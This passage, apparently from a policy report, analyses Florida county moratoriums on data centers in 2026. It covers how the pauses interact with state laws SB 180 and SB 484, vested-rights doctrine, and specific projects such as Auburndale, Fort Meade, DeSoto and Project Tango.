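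Developers could also avoid a 50 MW threshold, because it depends on the peak demand they anticipate. A company could propose 49 MW, or build a 40 MW first phase and ask to expand after the pause ends. The county would have to judge whether the forecast was honest. A pause on data centers of every size avoids that problem, but it also stops small ones that few residents had complained about.

Flagler's commissioners discussed this trade-off before their final vote. Their draft covered only "large-scale" data centers and large load customers. Commissioner Andy Dance wanted to remove those limits so that staff could study each type of data center before any arrived, according to Palm Coast Observer's *Flagler County approves one-year data center moratorium* (2026). Commissioner Kim Carney seconded the motion to widen the pause, and she expected that the permanent rules would have to distinguish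 between types. Dance's reasoning makes sense for a one-year pause but would be weaker for permanent rules, which should reflect what the study finds about each type.

### Alachua County's approach

Alachua County relies on its existing rules. It explained to residents that those rules already exclude large-scale data centers, so a developer would first need the county to change them.

This approach has no expiry date, and because the commissioners do not need to adopt a new restriction, it avoids some of the legal doubt about moratoriums. However, anyone can still apply for the changes, and the commissioners would have to vote on the request without the special data center rules that other counties are writing during their pauses. Alachua's statement is also about large-scale facilities, so a small data center might still qualify as similar to a use the code allows.

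The approach works only if the code excludes data centers. Norton told Sarasota's commissioners that staff did not believe data centers were a permitted use there either, but needed a "deeper dive" to make sure. Sarasota's code allows a "data processing center" as a type of office, which a developer's lawyer could argue covers a modern data center. Sarasota adopted a pause while staff checked. Pasco's planning director and Miltenberger similarly disagreed over whether industrial zoning was enough. Alachua has given more detailed reasons for its reading than Pasco did, but a developer could still challenge it.

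### Why published counts differ

The 12 counties counted at the start of this section are those where a local report or the county's own documents show that commissioners adopted a pause: Citrus, Nassau, Clay, Hernando, Lake, Sarasota, Pasco, DeSoto, Flagler, Palm Beach, Leon and Orange. Adding Martin and the last five counties in the table brings the total to 18. The count of 12 excludes cities and counties that had only ordered a draft. Some of those may have adopted a pause since, so 12 is a minimum.

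Many published counts exceed the number of moratoriums adopted at the time because they include proposals. Newborn's early report on Pasco also listed Hernando, Citrus, the city of Zephyrhills and five other counties as enacting moratoriums, though Hernando and Zephyrhills had yet to take their final votes. Combining a city with counties is reasonable for measuring public opposition but not for working out how much of the state a pause covers. In a June 18 article on the Florida commentary site The Invading Sea (2026), Kevin Doyle, writing for an industry group, named Citrus, Hernando, Pasco and Pinellas as counties that "consider and even pass" moratoriums, but only Citrus had clearly adopted one by then.

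Joshua Florence, a candidate for the Putnam County commission, proposed a moratorium for the county on July 14 in *Preparing Putnam County for Large-Scale Data Center Development* (Florence, 2026). The proposal lists enacted, advanced and considered pauses separately, but it was out of date on Hernando County, which had adopted its ordinance three weeks earlier.

Reports also differ on which counties have adopted permanent bans. Averhart wrote in June that Walton and Jackson counties had recently done so, while NewsRadio WFLA named Wakulla and Jackson. One station may have confused Walton and Wakulla, two Panhandle counties with similar names. Palm Beach's list gives Walton and Jackson one-year pauses and does not mention Wakulla. Eddington's remark at the Santa Rosa meeting that Walton was "already trying" to stop data centers completely also suggests that Walton had not yet adopted a ban.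 The one-year figures for Walton and Jackson are probably right, though Palm Beach was wrong about Leon. If Wakulla did adopt a ban, it should be counted separately from the pauses because it has no end date.

Rejecting a project is different from adopting a moratorium. Palm Beach's commissioners rejected Project Tango, a large data center proposal, in July and adopted a moratorium two months later. A count that combined rejected projects and moratoriums would include Palm Beach twice.

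### What the counties have done with the time

None of these counties appears to have adopted permanent data center rules by early December. Most had been at work for less than six months, and Orange had only just started. Clay's ordinance lists subjects for its staff to study, including electrical grid capacity, suitable zoning, wetlands and coastal ecosystems, and rules adopted elsewhere. Pasco has outlined a similar study. Lake's commissioners extended their pause to allow more time to write rules, which suggests that the first period was too short.

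Palm Beach County has made the most visible decisions about how to use its pause. Its staff report lists larger landscape buffers, minimum distances from other uses, sound studies and coordination with utilities as possible requirements. In August, commissioners discussed adding limits on water use, noise and heat, and creating a permanent task force to follow the industry, according to WPTV's *Palm Beach County commissioners give initial approval to 1 year moratorium*.

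Palm Beach County commissioners also considered requiring companies to disclose who would own or operate a data center. The applicant for Project Tango had been anonymous, and Commissioner Sachs said it was important to know "who owns the damn thing". Staff warned that such a rule might conflict with state law, which lets developers stay anonymous for up to a year, according to WLRN's *Palm Beach County commissioners put a halt on massive artificial intelligence data* (2026).

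In late September, Palm Beach County dropped its plan for a task force of residents and decided to hire consultants instead, for up to $2 million (Hoffman, 2026, *Palm Beach County scraps resident task force for AI data centers*). Consultants are better placed than volunteers to model noise or check a developer's forecast of its electricity use, and rules based on that work may be easier to defend in court. Residents lose a formal role in writing the rules, though they can still speak at the public hearings. The county has to choose the consultants and get their findings before its one-year pause ends in September 2027.

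## Can a Florida county lawfully pause data centers?

A county can probably pause data centers of 50 MW or more, but its power to pause smaller ones is doubtful. No Florida court appears to have ruled on either question. SB 180, the 2025 hurricane-recovery law, voids stricter local planning rules until October 1, 2027. SB 484, the 2026 data center law, preserves local planning powers over very large electricity customers, but many county pauses also cover data centers too small to fall under it.

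### What SB 180 forbids

Florida courts accepted temporary moratoriums long before either law existed. A draft ordinance, apparently Madison County's, in WWALS's *Regular Meeting Jul 08 2026 Agenda* (2026) cites a 2004 appeals court decision, WCI Communities v. City of Coral Springs. According to the draft, that decision requires a moratorium to aim to preserve the status quo and to be rationally connected to the government's effort to change its development rules. A one-year pause while staff write data center rules should pass that test easily.

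However, state law can take away a local government's power to regulate something, which lawyers call preemption. Section 28 of SB 180 does this for much of local planning. Its full text appears in Weiss Serota Helfman Cole & Bierman's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), which the law firm filed for 25 cities and counties that want the courts to strike SB 180 down. Until October 1, 2027, local governments may not propose or adopt:

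- a "moratorium on construction, reconstruction, or redevelopment" of property that Hurricane Debby, Helene or Milton damaged;
- "more restrictive or burdensome" amendments to a comprehensive plan or land development regulations;
- "more restrictive or burdensome" procedures for reviewing or approving site plans, development permits or development orders.

The section applies to every county named in at least one of the federal disaster declarations for those three storms, which includes all 67 Florida counties. It is retroactive to August 1, 2024, and makes any prohibited measure "null and void ab initio" (void from the start).

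The clause on moratoriums would not stop a county from pausing construction on a pasture that the storms didn't damage. The other two clauses are the obstacle, because refusing every data center application for a year is arguably both a more restrictive development rule and a more burdensome procedure.

A separate part of SB 180 applies for one year after any hurricane makes landfall. It bars "impacted local governments" from adopting a moratorium on construction on any property, damaged or not. These are counties that are in a federal disaster declaration and at least partly within 100 miles of the storm's track, along with their cities. Hernando's commissioners found that their county was not an impacted local government under this rule. News reports sometimes confuse this rule with the law's restrictions from the 2024 storms, which end in October 2027. Business Observer, for example, gave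 that end date but also described those restrictions as lasting a year after landfall.

Residents, businesses and in some cases "any person" can sue to enforce SB 180, and a challenger who wins can recover attorneys' fees, according to *How Florida's 2025 Emergencies Law Sped Up Hotel Approval on Miami Beach* (Madrid, Sellers and colleagues, 2026). For certain claims, the challenger must first give the local government 14 days' notice. If the government does not back down, the challenger is entitled to a preliminary injunction while the case continues.

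Madrid and colleagues, whose firm represented the developer, describe how a hotel project used the law. In February 2025, Miami Beach began requiring city commission approval for certain hotels. Because the city adopted this requirement after August 1, 2024, the lawyers treated it as suspended, and the project went directly to a design board made up mainly of architects and other professionals. The requirement was unrelated to hurricanes. A data center developer could try the same argument against a moratorium.

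### Palm Beach County's answer

Palm Beach County has published the most explicit argument that a pause is lawful. The project manager for its ordinance was an assistant county attorney, and the staff report sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. SB 484 created section 163.326 of the Florida Statutes, under which local governments "shall maintain the authority" over planning and land development regulation "with respect to large load customers".
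2. The county's pause uses the state's definition of a large load customer, with its 50 MW threshold.
3. The county may therefore adopt development rules and comprehensive plan amendments for these customers.
4. The Legislature passed section 163.326 after SB 180 and did not limit the county's authority in it.
5. The pause, and any permanent rules that follow it, therefore do not conflict with SB 180.

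Palm Beach County's staff also exempted storm-damaged property so that the pause would comply with SB 180's clause on moratoriums. The exemption addresses only that clause, and the county depends entirely on section 163.326 for the ban on "more restrictive or burdensome" rules.

The argument relies on the principle that when two laws conflict, courts often give effect to the later and more specific one. SB 180 covers nearly all development, while section 163.326 covers one kind of electricity customer. The section took effect when Governor DeSantis signed SB 484 on May 7, 2026, before any county pause with a known adoption date. Most of SB 484's other provisions took effect on July 1.

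A developer could reply that SB 484 only preserves the authority counties had in May 2026. The Florida Legislature wrote that local governments "maintain" the powers "granted by law", and SB 180 had already suspended their power to adopt stricter rules. SB 484 also never mentions SB 180. Elsewhere in the law, when legislators wanted a hearing on water permits despite an existing provision, they wrote "notwithstanding" and named that provision.

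But the developer's reading would leave section 163.326 with little effect. The Legislature found that data centers and other large load customers may raise "unique planning, infrastructure, and compatibility considerations", and it intended local plans and regulations to address them. A county can hardly do that if it may only keep or loosen rules it wrote before anyone proposed such buildings. The county's position is therefore more persuasive for sites of 50 MW or more, though a court could disagree.

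Other readers of the law have mostly sided with the counties. The Florida Association of Counties' *Data Center Transparency and Utility Cost Protections* (2026) concludes that the bill "explicitly affirms" county authority over large load customers. In Santa Rosa County, Commissioner Smith proposed a moratorium after SB 484 passed, and the Santa Rosa Press Gazette reported that the law allows local governments to restrict data centers. But Smith warned residents who wanted a complete ban that it would be "easily defeated", according to Averhart.

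Pinellas County was less sure. Days before DeSantis signed the bill, WUSF reported that SB 180 had inadvertently made a data center ban impossible there. FOX 35 Orlando's *DeSantis signs bill regulating costs, water use tied to large-scale data centers* reported that, after the signing, county leaders were still waiting for legal opinions on whether the new law overrode parts of SB 180. Nassau County invited Nabors, Giblin & Nickerson, a law firm that specializes in local government, to explain how the two laws fit together. In July, a regional planning official emailed a recording of that presentation to Putnam County (Nolen, 2026, *Data Center Discussion SB-484 & SB-180*).

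### Pauses that reach below 50 MW

Section 163.326 protects local authority only over large load customers. Pasco's pause covers every data center, though those up to 2.5 MW may qualify for an exception, and Hernando's has no minimum size. Neither county can use Palm Beach's argument to defend its pause on data centers too small to be large load customers.

This gap covers a large part of the industry. The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), written by committee staff, describes small data centers as using 1 to 5 MW and medium ones 5 to 20 MW. Hyperscale sites generally start between 40 and 100 MW, so even some of these could fall below the legal threshold.

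Three arguments inferred from the wording of the statutes could protect a pause on smaller sites. No court, agency or county attorney appears to have publicly endorsed any of them.

A county could point out that SB 180 treats moratoriums separately from other rules. In the year after a hurricane, the law bars moratoriums on any property. Until October 2027, it bars them only on property that the 2024 storms damaged. If legislators had wanted to stop all moratoriums until then, they could have used the broader wording again. But a moratorium can also be an amendment to the development code, as Palm Beach's is, and SB 180 bars stricter amendments whatever a county calls them.

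A county could also argue that its pause is no stricter than its earlier rules. Pasco's planning director, David Engel, says the county code never permitted data centers. If he is right, a developer could not have built one in August 2024 either, so the pause changes little. But a landowner could have applied for a rezoning then, and Pasco now refuses to process such requests, which looks like a more burdensome procedure. The argument is even weaker for Hernando, because its pause also stops lawful data centers from expanding.

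The remaining argument relies on the opening of section 163.326, which refers broadly to "facilities with substantial electric or other utility demands", such as data centers. A 20 MW building arguably fits that description. But this language appears in the Legislature's findings, and a judge would probably give more weight to the sentence that preserves local authority, which names only large load customers.

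None of these arguments is as good as the one for large sites. Oddly, a county may therefore be able to stop a 100 MW campus while SB 180 protects a 5 MW building next door. If David Miltenberger could prove that Pasco County's industrial zoning allowed a data center in August 2024, he could plausibly claim that SB 180 voids the pause for his 19.9 MW project there. A court could void the pause for smaller sites and leave the rest in force.

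Palm Beach, Leon, Holmes and Walton counties therefore took less legal risk by setting their thresholds at 50 MW than Flagler's commissioners did by removing the size limit from their draft.

### Hillsborough's later start date

Hillsborough County chose to delay its planned moratorium until SB 180 expires. Its commissioners also asked staff to consider permanent land-use rules, including limits on using the county's drinking water for cooling (Hillsborough County, 2026). The county had no active data center applications, so commissioners may have seen little risk in waiting. A developer could still apply under the existing rules in the meantime.

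Waiting may not remove the legal risk entirely. SB 180 forbids local governments to "propose or adopt" stricter rules before October 1, 2027. If Hillsborough's commissioners vote on the ordinance before that date, an opponent could argue that they broke the law, even though the restriction would not start until SB 180 expires. The county could answer that the ordinance burdens no one before then. That answer seems reasonable, but the ban on even proposing stricter rules leaves some doubt.

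The same deadline affects the permanent rules that other counties are writing. Pasco's pause ends by mid-July 2027, about 11 weeks before the SB 180 freeze ends. New rules for sites of 50 MW or more could rely on section 163.326. Stricter rules for smaller sites would face the same objection as the pause, unless the county delayed them until October. Extending the pause to cover the gap would be another restriction that a developer could challenge.

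If a hurricane passed within 100 miles of the county and the federal disaster declaration included the county, the one-year ban on moratoriums would apply. The county could again cite section 163.326 for the largest sites, but a new pause or an extension would be much harder to defend for smaller ones because this ban also covers undamaged land.

### How SB 484 became law

The history of SB 484 gives the counties some support. Senator Bryan Avila, a Republican from Hialeah, filed the bill in January 2026. Three Senate committees approved it unanimously, and the full Senate passed it 37-0 on February 26, according to the Florida Senate.

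The House had a competing bill, HB 1007, that would have controlled much more tightly where data centers could go. *Proposed Florida Legislation Creates New Regulatory Framework for Hyperscale Data Centers* (May and Remmick, 2026) compares the two bills. As filed, HB 1007 would have applied to data centers of 25 MW or more, kept them off land designated for agriculture, conservation, homes or mixed uses, and required a setback of at least 500 feet. A board of the governor and cabinet would have reviewed private hyperscale projects, and counties could have adopted ordinances against such projects without considering their economic benefits.

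HB 1007 would have settled some of the current legal doubt, but it would also have given the state a larger role. Its 25 MW threshold would have covered more sites than SB 484 does, though not Miltenberger's site.

DeSantis had asked lawmakers to regulate data centers, which put him at odds with President Donald Trump, who in December 2025 directed the Justice Department to sue states over AI regulations that it considered too burdensome. The Miami Herald's *Florida Senate passes data center restrictions amid Trump AI intrigue* cited an NBC News report, based on an anonymous source, that the White House also called Florida officials to oppose DeSantis's AI bills. Those bills included a separate measure on chatbots and children, so it is unclear how much of the opposition concerned data centers.

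For months, no House committee heard the data center proposal. It began to advance in late February, and on March 11 the House amended SB 484 and passed it 92-16. The Senate accepted the changes 31-6 on March 13, the last day of the regular session.

The Senate was no longer unanimous, mainly because of a disagreement over secrecy. Florida Senate's *CS for SB 484* (2026), an earlier version of the bill, would have voided nondisclosure agreements that stopped public agencies from telling residents about a possible data center. An agency that signed one after July 1, 2026, could have faced a fine of up to $1,000. The House removed this ban, and many senators said they were disappointed, according to Miami Herald's *How Florida aims to protect consumers from data centers*. Avila said he would return to the subject in the next session.

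The final law lets cities and counties sign nondisclosure agreements, as WUSF's *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers* (2026) reported. The Florida Association of Counties' summary still lists a ban on these agreements because it describes the bill before the House changed it.

Florida law lets a company considering a site in the state ask an economic development agency to keep its plans confidential for 12 months. Most companies can then ask for up to 12 more, but SB 484 ends that extension for data centers. A data center company can still keep its plans confidential for as long as most of the county pauses last.

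Legislators also removed the required minimum distances between data centers and schools or homes, leaving local governments to decide on locations. "Now our local people are in control," Senator Gayle Harrell, a Republican from Stuart, said after the vote. Her remark does not settle what the law means, but it fits the counties' view that legislators expected them to regulate these projects. Dropping the statewide distance rules in favor of local control would be strange if counties could not adopt their own until October 2027.

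Besides its electricity and water rules, the law requires an independent study of data centers by July 1, 2027, with recommendations on how to choose sites and reduce harm. Most of the one-year pauses will have expired or be close to expiring by the time counties can read it.

### The challenge to SB 180

If the courts struck down SB 180's planning restrictions, most of the doubt about whether counties can lawfully pause data centers would disappear. Twenty-five cities and counties challenged the restrictions in a lawsuit filed in Leon County on September 29, 2025. They include Orange and Manatee counties, which have since taken up data center moratoriums.

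The local governments argue that legislators used a hurricane bill to make a much broader change to planning law, although Florida's constitution limits each law to a single subject. The Miami Herald reported that early drafts contained the phrase "restrictive or burdensome," but the plaintiffs say in their complaint that section 28 was added by amendment on the last day of the 2025 session. They also claim that SB 180 interferes with their constitutional right to govern themselves and imposes an unfunded mandate by requiring them to spend money without providing any.

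The growth-management group 1000 Friends of Florida and an Orange County resident sued in early October, according to WFSU (2025), a Tallahassee public radio station. The city of Ocoee had already brought an administrative case after the Florida Department of Commerce rejected its revised comprehensive plan.

Judge Angela Dempsey heard the combined lawsuits in December 2025. Jason Gonzalez, a lawyer for the state, argued that local governments cannot use taxpayers' money to challenge laws that affect their own duties. Jamie Cole, representing the cities and counties, said nobody could tell what "more restrictive or burdensome" meant. He said a rule that allows denser apartments is easier on developers but may be harder on the people living nearby. Dempsey refused to block the law, according to WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025).

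Arza, Gassant and colleagues (2026) reported in *Florida 2026 Legislative Session* that in February 2026 the court dismissed nearly all of the local governments' claims, but not the one about unfunded mandates. The court found that the governments lacked standing (the right to bring a claim) on most of the others. Those dismissals did not decide whether SB 180 is constitutional. The case was still pending in late July, with no statewide injunction. SB 180 appears to have remained in force since then. In late September, Reed (2026) was still describing its effect on local ordinances in *How Florida Ties Localities’ Hands on Everything*.

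Another judge has meanwhile applied the law broadly. On August 7, Judge Sandra Upchurch ruled that Palm Coast violated SB 180 when it more than doubled its fire and transportation impact fees and raised its parks impact fees by 73 percent. Developers pay these fees toward public facilities. The judge treated them as a land development regulation, according to 93.1 Coast Country's *Judge Rules Against Palm Coast’s 2025 Impact Fee Increases* (2026), and the city was considering an appeal. FlaglerLive's *Judge Rules Palm Coast's Doubling of Impact Fees Illegal* (2026) called the decision a "devastating blow" to the city.

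The ruling suggests that pauses on smaller data centers may be unlawful, although the case did not concern data centers and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. If a higher fee counts as a stricter development regulation, a refusal to process any application probably does too. Palm Coast is in Flagler County, whose own pause covers data centers of every size.

### The failed repair and the state's position

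Senator Nick DiCeglie, who sponsored SB 180, tried to narrow it in 2026 with SB 840. The bill would have ended the statewide freeze in July 2026 and confined future limits to rebuilding after a hurricane. Those limits would have applied within 50 miles of a storm's track instead of 100. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, but the House never gave it a hearing (Busch 2026, *Local community planning has a double standard in Florida*).

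Busch works for 1000 Friends of Florida, which is suing over SB 180, and she argues that the state's laws now "say two opposite things" about local planning. Arza and colleagues confirmed that other measures to change SB 180's land-use limits also failed in the 2026 regular session. A developer could cite these failures against the counties, since legislators had a chance to end the freeze and did not. The counties could respond that the same Legislature passed section 163.326, which makes more sense as a specific exception if the general freeze would continue.

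The Department of Commerce has enforced SB 180 by sending local governments letters saying that their planning changes are void. Orange County received one in July 2025. But the department's secretary, Alex Kelly, has also opposed a large data center planned for about 1,300 acres in rural Polk County. In April 2026 he told the city of Fort Meade that the plans were "fundamentally flawed", according to WUSF's *Florida's commerce secretary comes out strongly against proposed AI data center* (2026).

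Kelly's letter suggests that his department would not be eager to defend data centers against a county pause. That could change after Donalds becomes governor in January. In any case, the department's view would not prevent a landowner or business from suing.

### Lawsuits in other states and federal action

No one appears to have sued a Florida county over a data center moratorium by early December. Developers have done so elsewhere, with results that depend partly on each state's laws:

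- **Hill County, Texas:** A developer sued for $100 million. The commissioners unanimously ended their moratorium two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a checklist for developers, according to the Texas Tribune. The county's top official thought the checklist was on firmer legal ground.
- **Chatham County, North Carolina:** ECO TIP West sued over a 12-month moratorium, saying it had already spent more than $11 million on its project and had secured vested rights. It wants the court to void the moratorium and declare the project exempt, as reported in North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026).
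- **Eagan, Minnesota:** A data center owner sued in June over a one-year moratorium on new and expanded data centers. It claims the city had no authority to adopt one and wants $50,000 in damages, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

The Texas case shows that a lawsuit can end a pause before a judge rules on it. A small Florida county might also end its pause rather than fight a lawsuit. SB 180 provides for court orders and attorneys' fees, not damages on the scale of the Texas claim, but a rural county could still struggle to pay if it lost.

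Federal action is a less immediate threat to the pauses. Trump's December 2025 order concerned state regulation of AI. It would not obviously apply to a county moratorium, which restricts land use whether a building runs AI models or stores bank records. Congress could try to override local decisions about data center sites, but that would be a much larger step than challenging a state's AI rules.

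## Which projects can go ahead despite a moratorium?

A moratorium mainly stops companies that have not yet applied. A project can usually continue if its owner has vested rights, if the existing zoning already allows a data center, or if the owner applied before the moratorium's cut-off date. Several of Florida's largest proposals meet at least one of these conditions, and others are in places that appear to have no moratorium.

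### Why pauses mostly affect future applications

A pause does not affect a project that already has the approvals a county has frozen. Under Palm Beach County's draft, a landowner whose zoning was settled could still seek building permits. Pasco and Hernando counties also freeze building permits, so their pauses can stop a project that has the right zoning but no building permit, although Hernando exempts projects with final development plan approval.

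Each county also has to decide what to do with applications it has already received. Florida courts generally do not guarantee applicants the old rules just because they filed before the rules changed. Under the pending ordinance doctrine, courts also let a local government apply a new rule to applications that arrive while it is publicly considering that rule. Pasco's retroactive start date fits that doctrine.

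Counties that exempt earlier applications are probably trying to avoid lawsuits. SB 180 gives applicants another ground to sue, and a company that has paid for months of traffic and noise studies has more to complain about than one that has never applied. Palm Beach County's planned exemption for complete applications still let the county impose conditions to limit substantial risks to public health, safety or welfare.

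A future cut-off date gives developers a reason to hurry. Martin County's commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium on October 27 (Sutton, 2026, *Martin County approves 1-year pause on new data center development*). A developer submitted plans for a data center of nearly 1 million square feet just before the moratorium took effect (Breckenridge, 2026, *Martin County commissioners explore options to stop proposed data center*). By December 2, the commissioners were looking for other ways to stop the project. Because the moratorium is in effect, Martin can be added to the 12 counties with a confirmed pause.

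### Florida's test for vested rights

Florida courts decide most vested rights claims under a doctrine called equitable estoppel, which prevents a government from going back on something an owner has reasonably relied on. The Florida Supreme Court applied it to zoning in Hollywood Beach Hotel Co. v. City of Hollywood (1976). The owner has to show that it:

1. relied in good faith
2. on some act or omission of the government, and
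3. changed its position so substantially, or took on such extensive obligations and expenses, that taking away the right would be highly unjust.

The company described earlier, with a 60 MW project on a pasture, would have a stronger claim to go ahead as its work progressed. If it had only signed a contract to buy the pasture, its claim would probably fail, because the county had done nothing for it to rely on. David Miltenberger was in roughly that position at Double Branch. If the county rezoned the pasture for a data center and the company then bought the land and paid for engineering, it would have a reasonable case. In 1975 a Florida appeals court held the town of Largo to zoning that a developer had relied on when it bought land. The company would have a strong case if it had a building permit and had finished the foundations.

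The good faith requirement limits these claims. A company that rushed to pour concrete after learning of a planned moratorium would have trouble showing good faith. Courts are also reluctant to protect an owner who relied on an approval that the local government had no power to give.

Favorable zoning alone protects a project less than vested rights do. Local governments can normally change zoning, and buying land does not generally entitle the buyer to keep the existing zoning. Some moratoriums still exempt projects that current zoning allows, either expressly or because they freeze only rezonings. Local governments can usually choose whether to grant that exemption, but a court can force them to respect vested rights.

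### What an owner could claim

An owner whose approved project a county had stopped could make several claims, and could combine them:

- **Equitable estoppel:** The owner asks a court to declare that the project may continue under the earlier rules. The usual remedy is permission to build.
- **The Bert J. Harris Jr. Private Property Rights Protection Act:** This 1995 Florida law lets an owner seek compensation when a government action "inordinately burdens" an existing use of land or a vested right to a specific use. The owner must first notify the government and give it time to make a settlement offer.
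- **A constitutional taking:** The owner argues that the restriction went so far that the government must pay for the property. This is difficult for a temporary pause. In Tahoe-Sierra, a 2002 case about building around Lake Tahoe, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium was not automatically a taking.
- **SB 180:** The owner asks a court to void the moratorium as a stricter planning rule.

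The Harris Act is one reason for counties to keep their pauses short. It generally excludes temporary effects, but a temporary restriction on development that lasts more than a year may qualify for compensation, depending on the circumstances. Leon County therefore runs a greater risk of having to pay compensation for its 18-month pause than counties with one-year pauses. A long extension of Hernando's pause would also increase that risk, although owners there can also seek relief through vested rights appeals and hardship exceptions.

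### The Auburndale Technology Center

Pace Road DC Development wants to convert two warehouses in Auburndale, a Polk County city between Tampa and Orlando, into a data center. The 75-acre industrial site is near Interstate 4 and Florida Polytechnic University. The data center would need about 350 MW at first and possibly 700 MW when complete, according to Commander (2026), in *Byron Donalds may soon face first big test as Florida governor*. If it ran at those levels all year, it would use as much electricity as about 231,000 Florida homes at first and 463,000 when complete.

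The site's history explains why a new moratorium would probably not stop it:

- **2023:** Auburndale annexed the property, which brought it under the city's zoning. In December the city approved it for industrial development, with permitted uses that the city says allow a data center.
- **Early 2024:** Construction of the first two buildings began.
- **December 2025:** Pace Road DC Development bought the property.
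- **November 2026:** The company submitted plans to convert the interiors into a data center.

The most contentious decision therefore came almost three years before most residents had a reason to object. An industrial rezoning for warehouses attracts much less attention than a hyperscale data center. Kveglis (2026) reports in *Proposed Auburndale data center draws scrutiny over power demand, water use* that hundreds of people packed a public workshop on November 10, where residents and local leaders challenged the developers over power and water. Six days later, at a City Commission meeting, residents raised concerns about noise and the distance to schools and homes.

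The developer estimates that the center would use about 4,665 gallons of water a day, or 1.7 million gallons a year. That is very low for a site of this size and implies a cooling system that evaporates little or no water. If the company buys that water from the city, it will not need its own state water permit.

The developer also expects the center to bring Auburndale $1 billion in new tax revenue over 15 years, an average of about $67 million a year. Residents cannot check either estimate against a finished building.

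In mid-November, Auburndale was considering a one-year moratorium on future data centers. The project would be exempt because its existing zoning allows data centers, according to Tampa Bay 28's reporting, which Commander cites. The exemption results from the type of moratorium the city proposed, and the city could try to write a broader one that also froze building permits for conversions.

The company would then probably claim vested rights. It could argue that it bought the property two years after the city had approved uses that included a data center, and that it paid for the site on that basis. The city could respond that an earlier owner obtained the approval and that the buildings can still be used as warehouses. The outcome would depend largely on how much the company had spent on the data center itself before the city began to consider a pause.

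The company could also use SB 180 to challenge a broader pause. Auburndale could respond with Palm Beach County's untested argument about SB 484, since the project is large enough for that argument to apply.

Aubrey Jewett, a political scientist at the University of Central Florida, told Newsweek that the owners might sue if local or state officials tried to stop the project. Jewett also thought the permits and regulatory approvals it still needs could be a way to stop it. Officials would need a reason connected to the permit to refuse it, such as a building code violation, and could not refuse it because of public opposition alone. The case has become an early test of Donalds's promise to let communities refuse data centers.

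### Fort Meade

The Fort Meade project, also in Polk County, is larger and faces more obstacles. The developer, Stonebridge, plans a 200-acre data center on a 1,300-acre property, and the center would need 1,200 MW of electricity, according to WUSF's *Fort Meade is one step closer* (2026). The city granted a zoning change and a tax break in 2025. On April 14, 2026, its commissioners approved a development agreement, for which the planning commission had recommended a 20-year term.

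Under Florida law, the local rules in force when the parties sign such an agreement generally govern the project for as long as the agreement lasts. A city can apply newer rules only after a public hearing and on limited grounds, such as when the new rules are essential to public health or safety, or when the developer supplied substantially inaccurate information. If Fort Meade's agreement follows that law, a later moratorium would probably not affect the project.

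State permits are a more serious problem. The city made its approval conditional on a water permit from the Southwest Florida Water Management District. The day after the vote, Commerce Secretary Alex Kelly wrote to the mayor that the project was "far from 'approved'". In that letter, FloridaCommerce (2026) objected that:

- the developer had not shown where the electricity would come from, and the local utility had no approved rates to protect other customers from the cost;
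- the estimated minimum demand of 50,000 gallons of water a day looked far too low for a 4.4-million-square-foot building;
- water restrictions in central Florida might prevent the city from getting even that amount;
- the developer had not named a company to operate the data center;
- the site plan included a railroad crossing without the railroad's approval.

Kelly's department does not issue the water permit, so the letter could not stop the project. But the letter went to the heads of the agencies responsible for water, the environment, transportation and wildlife, and it identified gaps that the developer would have to fill anyway. It is unclear whether the developer has since applied for the permit. No moratorium appears to cover the site, and the city's commissioners have supported the project.

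### DeSoto County

DeSoto County encouraged a data center project before adopting a pause. The developer, DCIP Group, wants to build more than a dozen data centers across 1,300 acres, starting at a decommissioned power plant. The company says gas turbines on the site could generate up to 4 gigawatts.

DeSoto County put the application into a "Rapid Response" program for economic development projects, and in March commissioners rezoned the first 34 acres. The company then applied to rezone more than 800 additional acres. According to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto County fast-tracked data center project, now commissioners may hit pause* (2026), planning director Misty Servia told a consultant in May that staff did not have time for the normal review and comment process.

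The speed may have left the project legally vulnerable. The county's comprehensive plan prohibits rezoning agricultural land for power plants, and planners reported that they could not find the project compliant. A consultant for DCIP replied that the rule covers only plants that provide a public service, while this one would supply only the data centers. Commissioners accepted that argument, but a court could reject it because state law requires rezonings to be consistent with the comprehensive plan. Such a ruling would also weaken any claim to vested rights.

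By June, residents were filling the commission's meetings. On June 23 the commissioners asked their attorney to draft a one-year moratorium that would exempt pending projects, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *After public outcry, DeSoto County moves forward on data center moratorium* (2026). The planning commission instead recommended including the 800-acre application. The county commissioners followed their attorney when they adopted the pause on July 28, so the cut-off date protected the 800-acre expansion. The first 34 acres already had their zoning, but it is less clear whether the pause could delay other approvals they might still need.

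The exemption did not guarantee approval. WGCU's *DeSoto data center proposal blocked again Wednesday night* (2026) reports that the project had another setback on October 28. The moratorium did not cover the pending rezonings, so the setback probably came through the ordinary approval process. It is unclear whether the setback is final.

### Project Tango in Palm Beach County

Project Tango is on Southern Boulevard in Loxahatchee, beside the Arden residential community. In 2016 Palm Beach County approved a plan for warehouses and a data center there. The owner, PBA Holdings, later applied to make the project much larger. The county staff report on the application lists 1,032,000 square feet of data center space and more than 2.3 million square feet of warehouses. Staff concluded that the request met the county's standards if the owner accepted certain conditions.

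Palm Beach County commissioners rejected the Project Tango expansion 5-1 on July 15 after a hearing of almost 12 hours, according to The Real Deal's *Palm Beach County nixes proposed Project Tango data center* (2026). They left the owner free to revise and resubmit the application. The vote did not affect the 2016 approvals, and construction continued under them, according to WPTV's *Palm Beach County denies Project Tango expansion*.

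The county adopted its moratorium on September 24. On October 7, county staff allowed the data center space to grow from 200,000 to nearly 700,000 square feet without a vote by the commissioners (Engelhardt, 2026, *Project Tango grows*). The approval allowed about two-thirds of the data center space that the commissioners had rejected in July.

It is unclear why the moratorium did not prevent this. The owner may have submitted a complete request before the pause began, or may expect a peak below 50 MW. Staff may also have treated the request as a change within the 2016 approval.

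Project Tango is protected mainly by its 2016 approval, but people disagree about how much that approval covers. At the July hearing, Commissioner Marci Woodward said she was "more convinced now than ever" that the proposed data center was not the one the county had approved. An owner who got permission for a modest data center a decade ago has a good claim to build it, but a weaker claim to build an AI site several times larger, because the county never considered the electricity, cooling and noise involved. *Palm Beach County rethinks data center rules* (Brutus, 2026) reports that in October the county was reconsidering its rules, including who should have the final say on the project.

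### Project Jarvis and the Holder site

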